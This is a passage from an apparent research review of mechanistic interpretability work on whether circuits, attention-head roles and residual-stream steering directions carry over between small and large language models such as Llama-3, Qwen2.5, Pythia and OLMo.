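Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Llama and Gemma solve the task differently, using many heads. The patching scores support this for Gemma, but Llama's leading head stands out more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's. For Llama, the conclusion depends mainly on how early the answer becomes visible in the residual stream. They reduced the stream to the two directions with the most variation and checked whether "Yes" and "No" questions separated. The questions separated only after the layer with the leading heads in the Qwen models, but before it in Llama and Gemma,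 from about layers 13 and 18 respectively.

However, the answer could be present earlier in the Qwen models, in a direction with less variation. A classifier trained to read it from the whole stream would be a better test. The difference may also exist because the Llama and Gemma models had been trained to follow instructions.

### Predicting a large model's circuit

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict which heads and MLPs matter in a large model from a small model's circuit. They first scored every component of the small model by its importance for a task. A matrix *W* then converts these scores into scores for the large model:

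large-model scores = small-model scores × *W*

For Llama-3 1B and 3B, *W* has 528 rows and 700 columns, one for each component. To learn it, the researchers converted each predicted score into a number *m* between 0 and 1 and ran the large model with mixed activations:

activation used = *m* × original activation + (1 − *m*) × corrupted activation

Training adjusts *W* so that the mixed model's output stays close to the original, with a penalty for keeping too many components. This requires running the large model many times, but not knowing its actual circuit. Because of these runs, the method saves work only if researchers can reuse *W* for new tasks.

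They tested this on six tasks: the names task, addition, subtraction and three sets of multiple-choice questions. In the strictest test, they trained *W* on five of the tasks and predicted the circuit for the sixth. They kept the highest-ranked components, corrupted the rest and averaged the faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. An untrained *W* scores about 0.25. For comparison, they ranked the large model's components by attribution, which estimates each component's importance directly from that model's gradients.

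| Small → large model | Predicted circuit | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.31 | 0.87 |

The predicted circuits beat direct attribution only in Llama-3 3B, where direct attribution did badly. Most of the advantage comes from addition (0.51 against 0.26) and subtraction (0.49 against 0.25). Direct attribution did no better than an untrained matrix on these two tasks. It scored much higher on the 8B model than on the 3B one, which doesn't fit Shao and colleagues' suggestion that attribution works less well in larger models.

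The small model's circuit helped in Llama-3 3B. When the researchers shuffled its scores before applying *W*, the average fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Matching layers by relative depth alone scored 0.25 on every task. This is consistent with the results on number comparison, because knowing the right depth isn't enough to choose between the heads in a layer.

Size differences can't fully explain the failures. Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B have nearly the same number of components (360 and 364), yet prediction hardly worked between them. Prediction also failed on the names task from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Medium, where the predicted circuit scored 0.25, compared with 1.42 for direct attribution.

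The training method is probably part of the problem. When the researchers trained and tested *W* on the same task, it could in principle have produced almost any ranking of the large model's components, whatever the small model's circuit, yet the Qwen models averaged only 0.29 to 0.31. Low scores are therefore poor evidence that two models organise their roles differently, while high scores on new tasks are better evidence that they have something in common.

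A matrix like this can handle duplication, because it can map one small-model head's score to several heads in the large model. Specialisation is harder. If a copying head split into one for names and one for numbers, its score alone couldn't show which of the two a new task needs. *W* would have to use the scores of other components to determine that.

### Name movers in three 1B models

In the names task, a claim about a head's role can carry over to another model even when an instruction based on that claim doesn't. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) looked in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE for heads with the same attention pattern as GPT-2 small's name movers. In each model, Xu jointly ablated the five heads that most favoured the right name over the other at the last position. As a control, Xu also ablated ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

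| Model | Layers of the five heads | Change in accuracy | Average change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 10, 11, 13 | +7 points | +3 points |
| OLMo 1B | 12, 13, 14 | −17 points | −10 points |
| OLMoE | 9, 11, 12 | −18 points | −1 point |

All three models have heads in their late layers that attend to the right name. For Pythia, Tigges and colleagues also showed that name movers act directly on the output. But ablating these late heads clearly impairs the model's ability to give the right name only in OLMoE, and only partly. In OLMo, the difference between ablating these heads and ablating random ones is within the variation between the random sets. Pythia does slightly better without the heads.

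Xu concludes that Pythia's name movers only reflect an answer already computed in earlier layers, mainly because ablating previous token heads in earlier layers lowered accuracy by 82 points. But the name movers may depend on the output of those heads, so this result doesn't show that the name movers contribute nothing. Compensation could also make them look unimportant, since Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia 1B fully recovers from the loss of heads that retrieve the name.

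One of Xu's own results fits compensation better. Ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points. Ablating them together with the name movers lowered it by 53 points and reduced the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model preferred the wrong name. If the effects added up, accuracy would have fallen by only 26 points. However, ablating the entire late-layer set also raised accuracy, by 8 points, which is hard to explain if the backups are among those heads.

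The result can also depend on the measure. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads barely changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the S-inhibition role had disappeared.

These three models come from different families, so Xu's results can't show that size caused the differences. *Start Making Sense(s)* found a similar problem within the Pythia family. Ablating the 410M model's heads for ambiguous words had a small effect, which was clearest in the first 12 layers and had disappeared by the final layer.

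A method for finding the heads in the new model would be more useful to researchers than a list of heads to remove. For the names task, they could look for heads in late layers that attend to the right name, then ablate them together with any backup heads.

### Carrying over directions instead of heads

Researchers can avoid having to match heads between models by working with directions in the residual stream. If several heads share a role in the large model, their outputs may still add up to the same kind of signal. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more similar across training runs than attention heads, although they used a different measure for each.

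*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes how to take a direction that changes a small model's behaviour and transfer it to a larger model in the same family. Researchers fit a linear map from the small model's activations to the larger model's, then use the map to convert the direction. *VERS* (2026) did this with a direction from Qwen3-1.7B. In every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to one with 235 billion parameters, the converted direction shortened the output and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt.

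This still requires access to the large model, because the researchers had to fit the map on its activations and tune the intervention's strength separately for each model. A more detailed tool, which explains activations in words and then rebuilds them, transferred less well, recovering 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model but only 33–39% in the 8B and 30B models. A successful intervention on a direction also doesn't show which heads normally write it, so the large model could have split the role among any number of them.
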